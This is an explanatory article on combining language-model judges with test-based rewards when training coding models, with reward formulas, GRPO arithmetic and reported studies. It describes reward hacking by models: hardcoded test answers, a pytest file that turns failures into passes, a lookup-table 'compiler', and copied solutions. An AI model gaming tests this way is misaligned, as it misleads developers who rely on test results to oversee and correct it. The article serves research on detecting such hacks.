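# Language-model judges of code quality alongside test-based rewards

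## What do tests reward, and what could a judge add?

Language models learn much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives an automatic score called the reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For programming, the score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that call the model's code with known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Tests are easy to run, but because nobody has to read the code, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code or by interfering with the program that runs the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. One remedy under study is to add a judge, another language model that reads the code, grades it for qualities that tests do not measure, and contributes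 its grade to the reward.

### From prompt to update

In one round of training, developers give a task description (the prompt) to the model being trained (the policy). The policy writes several solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program runs each solution against the tests in an isolated environment and assigns a reward, usually 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward solutions more likely and low-reward solutions less likely.

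The tests often come from existing projects. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how it gets tests from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. An automated pipeline splits each merged pull request into the repair and the tests that came with it, puts the project back into its broken state, and accepts the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The accepted tests can therefore distinguish one particular bug from one particular repair, but they may not match the task description. The team found tests that check behaviour unrelated to the described task, and tests that expect the original author's typing errors in the output.

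A common algorithm for the update is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. The older algorithm it is based on needs a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of the group of solutions. A solution's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the implementation that *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) describes, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update changes the likelihood of good and bad lines in that answer in the same direction.

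### Three solutions with the same reward

Suppose the policy must write a function, `to_seconds`, that converts durations such as `1h30m` into seconds. It can see three tests: `45s` should give 45, `2m` should give 120, and `1h30m` should give 5400. Here are three solutions it might produce.

```python
# General
import re
def to_seconds(text):
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
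    return sum(int(n) * units[u] for n, u in pairs)

# Hardcoded
def to_seconds(text):
    return {"45s": 45, "2m": 120, "1h30m": 5400}.get(text, 0)

# Tampering
def to_seconds(text):
    return 0
# ...plus a new file that turns every test failure into a pass
```

The general solution finds each number and its unit, multiplies the number by the unit's conversion factor, and adds the results. The hardcoded solution looks up the three test inputs in a table and returns 0 for any other input. The tampering solution converts nothing and adds a file that pytest, a common Python test runner, loads automatically at startup. Code in that file changes each failure to a pass before pytest reports it. All three solutions pass all three tests and earn a reward of 1.

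If these three make up the whole group, the average reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the tests don't push the policy toward any one of them. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* points out more generally that identical rewards within a group provide no relative advantage, though a separate term that keeps the policy near its starting point may still move it a little.

The problem starts when a fourth solution fails. Suppose it is an honest attempt that reads the last letter as the unit and everything before it as the number, so it handles `45s` and `2m` but crashes on `1h30m` and gets a reward of 0. The average reward is now 0.75, and the three passing solutions are equally far above it. The update therefore reinforces the lookup table and the tampering as strongly as the real parsing, and makes the fourth solution less likely. Most programmers would rather inherit the fourth solution,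 which only needs a loop to be complete.

Anyone who reads the code can tell these solutions apart in seconds. The keys of the lookup table are exactly the test inputs. The tampering function ignores its argument, and no conversion task requires a file that edits test results. A reader can see how the code produces its outputs, while the tests only compare them. However, the general solution above returns 1800 for the malformed input `1x30m` because it silently skips the part it cannot parse. A reader could easily miss this error, but a single extra test would expose it.

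Held-out tests, which the policy cannot see, are the obvious alternative to reading the code. A held-out test that checks that `10m5s` gives 605 catches the lookup table. It catches the tampering only if someone runs it in a clean copy of the project, because otherwise the added file turns this failure into a pass as well.

Both cheats have been reported in practice. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's automated review of trajectories (full records of commands, file reads and edits) that one of its models produced on training tasks. The review found overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of trajectories, tampering with the program that runs the tests in about 8%, and tampering with the tests' expected results in about 4%. The team had already tried to make cheating harder, for example by removing later commits from the project history. Trajectories with these behaviours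 passed less often than the 60% average, with pass rates of 52% for overfitting and 41% for tampering with the test-running program. The model may have cheated mostly on tasks where it was stuck. The sessions that passed still counted as successes, and the automated reviewer may have mislabelled some trajectories.

Tests also miss bugs that don't come from cheating. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gave coding agents a problem statement and one correct solution, then had them look for bugs in submissions that the official tests accept. One agent found verified bugs in 589 of the 20,375 submissions audited, or about 3%, and five agents together found them in at least 906.

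### Readability, generality and special-casing

Developers may ask a judge to grade several qualities, and three come up often. Readability is how easily another programmer can follow the code and change it. Generality is whether the code handles every input that the task description covers. Absence of special-casing means that the code does not treat the tested inputs separately from the rest. Code can have some of these qualities and lack others, as one more solution to the toy example shows. It uses sixty lines to walk through the text character by character, with variables named `x`, `x2` and `tmp` and three nearly identical branches for hours, minutes and seconds. This code is hard to read, but it is general because it works for every valid duration.

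| Solution | Passes visible tests | Readable | General | Free of special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardcoded | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tampering | yes, by altering results | yes | no | yes |
| Honest near-miss | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ugly | yes | no | yes | yes |

The hardcoded function is one clear line, so a judge that grades only readability would rank it above the ugly parser. A reward based on that grade would make the cheating easier to read without discouraging it.

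Strictly speaking, the function in the tampering row contains no special-casing, since it treats all inputs alike and gets them all wrong. Developers who worry about tampering therefore have to ask the judge about it separately. Some branches for particular values are also legitimate. If the task description says that the word `never` should return -1, the line for `never` is a requirement. The judge needs the task description to tell a required exception from a cheat, and seeing the tests also helps.

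### Kinds of judge and what each one reads

The simplest judge to run is a trained reward model, a language model that developers have trained further on labelled or ranked examples to score solutions. It typically reads the task and the solution and returns a number without reasons. *The Verification Horizon* states that such models can score any number of trajectories at negligible cost, but the Qwen Team decided against using one for tasks from real users, judging that it reduces very diverse intentions to a fixed proxy that loses information. If the training examples contained no lookup tables, there is little reason to expect the model to give a low score to a lookup-table solution for `to_seconds`.

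A prompted judge is a general-purpose model used without special training. Developers give it the task, the code and perhaps the tests, and ask for a single verdict or score. The material they provide limits what the judge can detect. A judge that receives only the function `return 0` can detect that the function is wrong, but not that the solution came with a file that falsifies test results. For web pages, where the model receives both code and screenshots, the Qwen Team lists subjective bias, inconsistent criteria and incomplete coverage as drawbacks of asking for a direct score.

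Rubric judges, which score code against a written list of criteria one by one, are one answer to those complaints. The Qwen Team's rubrics for web pages average about 26 items per task, of which 38% concern function and the rest content, looks, layout, ease of use and technical matters. *Trace2Eval* (2026) groups eleven dimensions under accuracy, code quality and user experience, with weights of 50%, 35% and 15% derived from human judgments. A judge can score seven of the eleven by reading the source code. Checking whether the code runs at all, a concern in about a third of the annotators' written reasons, requires executing it.

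A rubric also depends on what its writer has seen. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a generator that produces rubrics without access to the correct repair, and contrasts it with earlier work by Shi and colleagues, who give their generator the correct repair and then have human developers revise the result. Access to the correct repair should make a rubric more precise, but it could also tie the rubric to one fix when several would work.

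An agentic judge can open files, run commands and try inputs of its own choosing, so it could call `to_seconds("10m5s")` and see the lookup table return 0. For web pages, the Qwen Team built a semi-automated version in which a model plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, a live browser carries them out, and the judge scores frames from the recording together with the source code. For very long tasks, the team uses an agent that inspects the whole codebase and assesses it against the specification over several rounds. These methods take more computation per solution than reading the code once.

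Any of these judges can also read the trajectory, the record of how the model produced the code, which is the only way to detect that it copied an existing solution. In the Qwen Team's review, about 4% of trajectories fetched the existing solution from somewhere, and 72% of those passed, well above the average. The copied code can be readable, general and free of special-casing because it may be the real repair.

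### Passing tests and acceptable code

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the most direct measurement of how much a judge could add in ordinary work, where there is no obvious cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with an automated grader that runs tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are among those projects. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

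Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR's researchers also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers treated that figure as the ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

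The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also produced more patches that passed without working, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality. Style is therefore only part of what the tests missed, and a judge that grades only style would not catch the patches that don't work.

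There are several reasons for caution about the 24-point gap. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have in a review. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has since had several successors, and Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that fast-improving models close gaps of this size quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The 68% figure may stay relevant longer for anyone building a judge. Maintainers turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, so a judge that imitates maintainers has that much noise in its target.

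Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a task whose tests import a function by a specific name that the task description does not require, so many valid solutions fail at the import. In a small, non-random check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the grader had rejected a valid patch, but OpenAI examined a selection of difficult tasks, where overly strict tests may well be more common. In principle, a judge could give these solutions credit, provided the reward lets a good grade make up for a failed test.

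Benchmark builders have begun to write down maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, presents a benchmark of 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build. A solution fails and scores zero if it has any "blocker", a flaw that a maintainer would refuse to merge. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of rubric items. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines held-out tests with a rubric that covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, cleanliness and project conventions. Cognition reports that each task took about 40 hours of work, which is feasible for 150 tasks but hard to imagine for a training set of many thousands. This is one reason for the interest in rubrics that a model can write.

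### A compiler that was a lookup table

METR's patches were small; the human ones changed about 17 lines on average. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 much larger programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each exercised one feature. Held-out tests combined the same features without adding requirements beyond the specification. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate how well the program works.

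The most striking case is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. As with `to_seconds`, the agent built a lookup table, but this one was larger, at 2,900 lines. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored each output under a fingerprint of the test program. Its "compiler" computes the fingerprint of its input, looks up the stored output, and emits a program that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

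Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favoured the version with the best visible score, so it selected the table over the real compiler. The study is evidence about selection by visible tests, but it did not involve training a model. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, though the size of the effect in training could be quite different.

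Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. Far more often, the agents wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that shared no record of the columns. Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap between visible and held-out results as reward hacking. That stretches the term, since the database agent built what the tests checked and, by their own account, was not cheating on purpose.

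Adding more visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25. A 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows another limit. It passes a well-known suite of over 900 C programs, yet on the SpecBench task it passed 98% of the visible tests and 83% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepts invalid programs it should reject. The suite used during its development contained only valid programs.

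Some of these failures would be much harder for a judge to catch than others. Almost any reader would flag a compiler without a parser. A judge would have to detect that something is missing from the database, whose reference version runs to 30,000 lines. Faulting the compiler that accepts invalid C would require the judge to recall a requirement that neither the code nor the tests indicate.

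## How is the judge's grade combined with the test result?

A training algorithm needs one number per solution, so developers who use both tests and a judge have to combine the two results. Let T be the test result, which is 1 if the solution passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let Q be the judge's grade between 0 and 1. How they are combined matters most when they conflict, as they do for two of the solutions to the `to_seconds` task. The honest near-miss crashes on `1h30m` but reads well, so T = 0 and Q = 0.9. The lookup table passes, but the judge gives it a low grade for special-casing, so T = 1 and Q = 0.1.

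### An honest failure against a passing hack

The table gives each solution's reward under the common rules. The weight w sets how much the grade counts, and L is the size of a penalty. For the last three rules, the judge has flagged the lookup table as a cheat.

| Rule | Reward | Honest failure | Hack | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | T | 0 | 1 | hack |
| Weighted sum (w = 0.5) | T + wQ | 0.45 | 1.05 | hack |
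| Product | T × Q | 0 | 0.1 | hack |
| Gate (w = 0.5) | T + wQ if T = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.05 | hack |
| Veto | T, or 0 if flagged | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Penalty (L = 1.5) | T, minus L if flagged | 0 | −0.5 | honest failure |
| Screening | T, flagged solutions left out | 0 | none | no comparison |

Under the weighted sum, the lookup-table hack scores higher than the honest near-miss for any w below 1.25. A larger w would reverse that order, but it would also put well-presented broken code ahead of working code with a poor grade. For example, if the judge gives the ugly sixty-line parser 0.1, the parser also scores below the near-miss, because it gets the same sum as the lookup table.

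*Option-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write code for unfamiliar software libraries, uses a weighted sum with three parts. The first scores execution in steps, from 0 for code that does not parse to 1 for code that passes automatically generated tests, with 0.3 for code that crashes. The second adds bonuses of 0.1 each for qualities such as avoiding redundancy and not rewriting what the library already provides. The third is the share of the group's solutions that produce the same output. Rewarding agreement is risky because five solutions with the same mistake earn more from this part than three correct ones.

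A gate prevents a good grade from making up for a failed test. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A trained grader scored the reasoning that the model writes before its code, and tests scored the code. A solution earns 1 for the correct format, 1 for passing all tests, and a reasoning grade between 0 and 1 that counts only if the tests pass. A correctly formatted solution therefore gets at least 2 if it passes and only 1 if it fails. The researchers argue that a trained grader is easier to exploit than a test, so if the scores were simply added, the model could raise its grade without writing better code.

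The model trained with the gate averaged 58.5% across the coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for the same model trained on tests and format alone. The gain is somewhat surprising because the grader was weak. On 219 hand-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, it ranked the good reasoning higher only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The judge's grade can also count under a weaker condition than passing tests. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), the task is to write code that reproduces a chart. A larger model that can read images grades the result, and the grade is 0 if the code crashes.

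*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025, recommends gating. It advises developers to reserve preference rewards, which include a judge's opinion on matters such as readability, for secondary goals and to make them conditional on passing the tests where possible. It warns against weighted sums in which such a score can offset a failed test. Fixed weighted sums were common in the reviewed papers, but authors rarely reported putting the parts on a comparable scale first. Without this step, a part that varies a lot can dominate one that is usually zero, whatever the assigned weights. The review also recommends that authors report how sensitive their results are to the weights and check each part of the reward against actual performance on the task.

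This advice protects against code that looks good and fails. It doesn't help against the lookup table, because the gate opens for every solution that passes. The product does a little better, cutting the hack's reward from 1 to 0.1. If the group of eight also contains an honest passing solution graded 0.9 and six failures, the average reward is 0.125, slightly above the hack's. But on a hard task, the hack may be the only solution that passes. Its advantage is then 2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 0.1, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor as the hack's reward.

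A veto counts a hack as a failure, much as a "blocker" does in Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, and a large enough penalty scores it below an honest failure. Screening removes the flagged solution from the update, so the policy learns nothing from it. All three methods need a yes-or-no verdict. Developers can ask the judge outright whether the code cheats, or they can flag every grade below some cut-off, though this may also flag ugly honest code. A false alarm does the least harm under screening, which only wastes an honest solution. A veto counts that solution as a failure, and a penalty may push its score lower still.

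### What happens to a small weight

With GRPO, a developer who only half trusts the judge cannot always make the tests dominate by setting w to a low value such as 0.1. Suppose that all eight solutions in a group pass, and the judge grades four of them 0.6 and four 0.7. With w = 0.1, the rewards are 1.06 and 1.07. The average is 1.065 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. With w = 1, the rewards are 1.6 and 1.7, the average is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The weight cancels because it multiplies both each reward's difference from the average and the standard deviation that GRPO divides it by.

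If a group is scored only by tests, and four solutions pass and four fail, the advantages are also +1 and −1. A difference of a tenth of a point in the judge's grade therefore has the same effect on the update as the difference between passing and failing the tests.

A single failure in the group restores the intended balance. If a failing solution graded 0.9 replaces one of the solutions graded 0.7, with w = 0.1, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and the passing solutions get 0.36 or 0.40, depending on their grade. The weight therefore limits the judge's influence only in groups where the test results differ. These groups become rarer as the policy improves. Once the policy passes almost all the tests, training depends on the judge's grades alone, including any biases in them.

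Fan and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because the reasoning grade still gives the policy something to learn from when every solution passes. The team at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, saw a danger in the same situation. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team does not divide by the standard deviation because this would massively amplify small differences in behaviour among equally correct solutions. In its settings for training an agent that writes tests, *ExecCritic* (2026) also subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

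Without the division, the advantages in the example are ±0.005 for w = 0.1 and ±0.05 for w = 1, compared with ±0.5 for a group that is half passes and half failures. The weight therefore affects the size of the update again. The judge's grades still determine the direction in a saturated group, but each update moves the policy less. Small steps in one direction can add up over a long training run, so removing the division slows any drift toward the judge's preferences but doesn't rule it out.

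At the other extreme, almost every solution fails. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Execution* with diffusion language models, which refine a whole draft repeatedly instead of writing it word by word. One such model, DiffuCoder, made ten attempts per task, and its test reward stayed near zero throughout training. In such groups of attempts, a gated judge would have no effect on the reward, while a judge in a weighted sum would alone determine how the attempts' rewards differ.

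The researchers did not use a language-model judge, but their results show how much the choice of reward matters. They trained DiffuCoder with several rewards, one at a time, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts passed. With the test reward, the model solved 53.9% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, and 14.9% of the harder LiveCodeBench. With a reward from Pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style without running the code, these figures rose to 67.1% and 15.5%. With a reward for any code that parses, the LiveCodeBench figure fell to 7.3%. The Pylint reward helped the second model they tested less than it helped DiffuCoder.

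### How large must a penalty be?

The penalty in the first table worked because the judge had flagged the hack. Real judges miss some hacks and flag some legitimate code, so whether a penalty works depends on whether hacking still increases the reward on average.

Suppose the policy can either attempt a task honestly, in which case it passes with probability p, or hack it, in which case it always passes. The judge flags a share r of the hacks (the catch rate) and a share f of the honest solutions that pass (the false-alarm rate on passing code). A flagged passing solution loses L, and a failing solution loses nothing. The average rewards are then:

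- for a hack, 1 − rL
- for an honest attempt, p(1 − fL)

Hacking stops paying when the first is no larger than the second. Rearranged, this gives

L ≥ (1 − p) / (r − pf)

as long as r is larger than pf. On a hard task where honest attempts pass 5% of the time, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the penalty must be at least 0.95 / 0.8975, or about 1.06. A penalty equal to the test reward is therefore too small. With L = 1, a hack still earns 0.10 on average because one in ten escapes the judge, while an honest attempt earns just under 0.05.

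The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty for other cases, with the false-alarm rate kept at 5%.

| Honest pass rate | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.91 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 1.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A veto has the same effect on the reward as a penalty of exactly 1, so by the same formula it is enough when the catch rate is at least 1 − p(1 − f). That threshold is 52.5% for a task that the policy solves honestly half the time, and a little over 95% for the task with a 5% pass rate. Vetoes are therefore least likely to be enough on the hardest tasks, where the incentive to hack is greatest.

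The calculation assumes that hacks always pass. If they pass only with probability h, the threshold becomes (h − p) / (hr − pf), which is slightly lower in the example. The calculation also ignores differences in effort. A lookup table is often quicker to write than a parser, which would favour the hack under a length penalty. Finally, the calculation compares average rewards, whereas GRPO uses advantages that depend on the other responses in the group.

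The most doubtful assumption is that the catch rate stays constant. A penalty discourages the hacks that the judge catches but not those it misses, so the judge may catch a shrinking share of the hacks that remain. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 50% on the hard task, the required penalty rises from 1.06 to 1.91.

One drawback of a very large penalty is that each false alarm takes more reward away from an honest solution. With L = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest passing solution still receives 0.85 on average, but at a false-alarm rate of 30% it receives only 0.1, hardly more than a failure.

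GRPO's normalisation causes another problem when the penalty L is large. Take a group with six honest failures, one honest pass and one hack that the judge has caught. With L = 1.06, the honest pass has an advantage of 2.64, the failures −0.35 and the hack −0.53. With L = 5, the hack's advantage falls to −2.57, but its reward lowers the group's average so much that the six failures are now above average, with an advantage of +0.27. The update therefore reinforces broken code, and the honest pass's advantage falls to 0.98.

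### SWE-RM: a judge that predicts the test result

The most detailed published experiment on adding a model's score to test rewards for software work uses a judge of correctness rather than style. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on about 100,000 trajectories of coding agents working on software issues. It labelled each trajectory as resolved or unresolved by running the tests that a correct repair should make pass. The reward model takes the whole trajectory and the final patch as input and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score, S, is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

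S therefore estimates success on the tests. An ugly repair that works should score high. A hardcoded repair might too, because any hack that passed the tests was a positive example in the training data.

The hybrid reward adds this score to the test result:

- 1 + S if the patch resolves the issue
- −0.5 + S if the agent does not finish
- S in all other cases

Apart from the deduction for unfinished work, this is the weighted sum with w = 1. That is the largest weight at which a failing patch can never score higher than a passing one, since a failure gets at most 1 and a pass at least 1. If S took the values of Q in the opening example, the hack would get 1.1 and the honest failure 0.9. Failing patches receive the judge's score too, which departs from the advice of Masud and colleagues but lets the policy learn something from a group in which every patch fails.

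Shum and colleagues argue that a score used in training must be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the trajectories that score 0.7 should be successes. If only 60% of those that score 0.9 succeed, the policy receives too much reward for doubtful work. Their evidence comes from two early versions of the reward model. When used to pick the best of several attempts, the two versions raised the agent's success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as training rewards, one led to steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

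Picking the best attempt only requires a good one to get the top score, but training uses every score. The successful version had about a third of the other's calibration error. It was also better at separating good attempts from bad ones, with an AUC (the probability that a random resolved trajectory scores higher than a random unresolved one) that was 0.095 higher. Because the data behind the two versions also differed, it is unclear from this comparison how much of the collapse was due to calibration.

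The paper's theoretical argument for calibration is also incomplete. It concludes that a calibrated score gives the same expected update as the true success labels, but this needs a further assumption. If half of a group's attempts succeed and the model gives all of them 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, yet every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Conversely, rescaling all the scores linearly to fit between 0.5 and 1 would ruin the calibration, but the normalised advantages would not change when training on the score alone. Calibration plausibly matters more in the hybrid, where differences between scores are weighed against the fixed step of 1 for passing the tests.

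The finished model has an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 on trajectories from two of Qwen's coding models, so it ranks about 22% to 23% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers used this model to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, sampling 16 trajectories per task. The training algorithm, GSPO, is related to GRPO and computes advantages the same way, including dividing by the standard deviation.

On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 51.8% for the model trained on tests alone. The model trained on the SWE-RM score alone improved faster at first but had weaker results later, which the researchers attribute to errors in the score. The table shows results on four other benchmarks, in per cent, and includes a run that used only the score of a poorly calibrated reward model.

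| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid's three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, which could partly be luck. It also beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other four benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On those four, training on the judge's score alone did about as well as training on tests alone, even though no tests were run on the policy's code during that training. But the poorly calibrated judge, which also had a lower AUC and had learned from only 5,000 trajectories, produced a much worse policy. Apparently a weak judge can hurt a policy far more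 than a good one helps it. The benchmarks measure how many tasks the policy solves, so its code may be no more readable despite the gain.

### What model developers report

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* comes closest to describing a commercial model whose reward includes code quality. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise, and consistent with software engineering principles. Cursor also adds auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for misusing tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. The style reward could come from a judge or from fixed rules.

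The team also watched for new behaviors during training and occasionally added rewards to counter them. It did so, for example, when the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to do everything through the terminal, neither of which tests would penalize.

Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, which it calculates as

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of words the model produces and reads (counted in tokens), its tool calls and its turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises ever more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2, and it takes another 5 units to cost 2 more. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on easy tasks but can afford to work longer on hard ones.

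The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a reward with several layers. The test score carries the highest weight, and a solution earns it only by passing both the tests for the repair and the tests for existing features. Fixed rules then subtract reward for behaviour such as repeated text or malformed tool calls, whether or not the solution passes. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. The team says that requiring both sets of tests prevents the agent from bypassing the intended logic or weakening the tests. This seems optimistic, because a lookup table that covers both sets would still earn the full test score.

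On top of these layers, a language-model judge scores the trajectory against a rubric. The rubric covers how the agent diagnosed the fault, checked its repair, and went about the work, for instance whether it ran the relevant tests after a fix. The team derived the criteria from failures in real trajectories. An untrained model did not follow the rubric reliably, so the team trained a judge by reinforcement learning on trajectories in which humans had marked the violations. The judge's reward is the share of true violations it finds, minus a fixed amount λ for each false one. If it finds three of four violations and adds one false flag, it earns 0.75 − λ. λ therefore sets the trade-off between the catch rate and false alarms, which together determine how large a penalty has to be.

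When selecting training data before the reinforcement learning stage, the team also removes or down-weights passing trajectories that rely on hardcoding, test tampering or other shortcuts.

Kuaishou found that T can be wrong. In an early audit, about 16% of trajectories contained at least one test-environment failure. One class of bugs produced wrong verdicts on 6–7% of samples, in effect flipping their rewards. After the team fixed most of these problems, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapses became about ten times rarer. With a gate, a good solution that fails the tests because of such an error also loses its judge's grade.

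Kuaishou does not use GRPO, partly because it wants to penalise a bad step without lowering the reward of the whole trajectory. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) has a similar aim but keeps GRPO, and works mainly on code for web pages. The compiler, a style checker and a language-model judge each deduct reward at specific lines, and the deduction shrinks with distance from the faulty line. A judge used this way can discourage one hardcoded branch with little penalty to the sound code around it.

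Other developers don't use judges for code that tests can check. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a training stage for tasks such as writing, translation and role-playing that combines fixed rules, trained reward models, and generative judges that write an evaluation. The report explains the combination by the weaknesses of each part: rules cover only what developers can state exactly, trained reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and generative judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. In the stage that trains reasoning, which includes competitive programming and scientific coding, each solution is graded as right or wrong. *CodeMidas* (2026), a recent method for training coding agents, uses GRPO with tests alone and no reward model.

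A judge can also improve a test-based reward without grading any solutions. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes an agent that examines training tasks beforehand and rejects those with unclear instructions or tests that do not match the instructions. These defects were much more common in tasks the policy never solved than in tasks it solved often. Filtering out the defective tasks made the test results more reliable without lowering performance on the team's standard benchmark. Because this judge does not grade the policy's solutions, training does not directly reward the policy for producing code the judge would favor.

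## Do judges catch hardcoding and test tampering that tests miss?

The penalty needed depends on the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which vary widely between studies. On short contest problems, judges have caught nearly every case of hardcoding. On whole-repository tasks, similar judges have missed from about a third to more than half of the hacks. The studies differ in how much the judge had to read, how the researchers obtained the hacks, and what they counted as a hack.

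### Contest problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting cheats: held-out tests, an automatic check for changes to the test files, and a judge. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit everything in its folder, which contained the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The judge saw the problem statement and the final solution file, but not the tests or the agent's trajectory, and labeled the solution a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A heuristic works for many inputs without solving the general problem, for instance by trying every possibility for small inputs and returning one fixed answer for large ones.

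On the 145 problems where the tests agreed with the problem statement, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in judging the solutions that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, wrote. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution that contained an adjustable parameter.

These results rest on very few hacks. The researchers report 12 among the 308 solutions from the two agents (the counts in their tables add up to 11), and only four were on the 145 clear problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The researchers mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or another check had flagged. Apart from some spot checks, they assumed the rest contained no hacks, so a hack that escaped every check would not count as a miss.

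Held-out tests were worse at telling cheats from mistakes. Counting a third agent, Gemini CLI, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest code that was too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test because the tests covered too few kinds of input. The researchers reviewed solutions of this kind because GPT-5 had labelled them heuristic, so here the judge caught something the tests missed.

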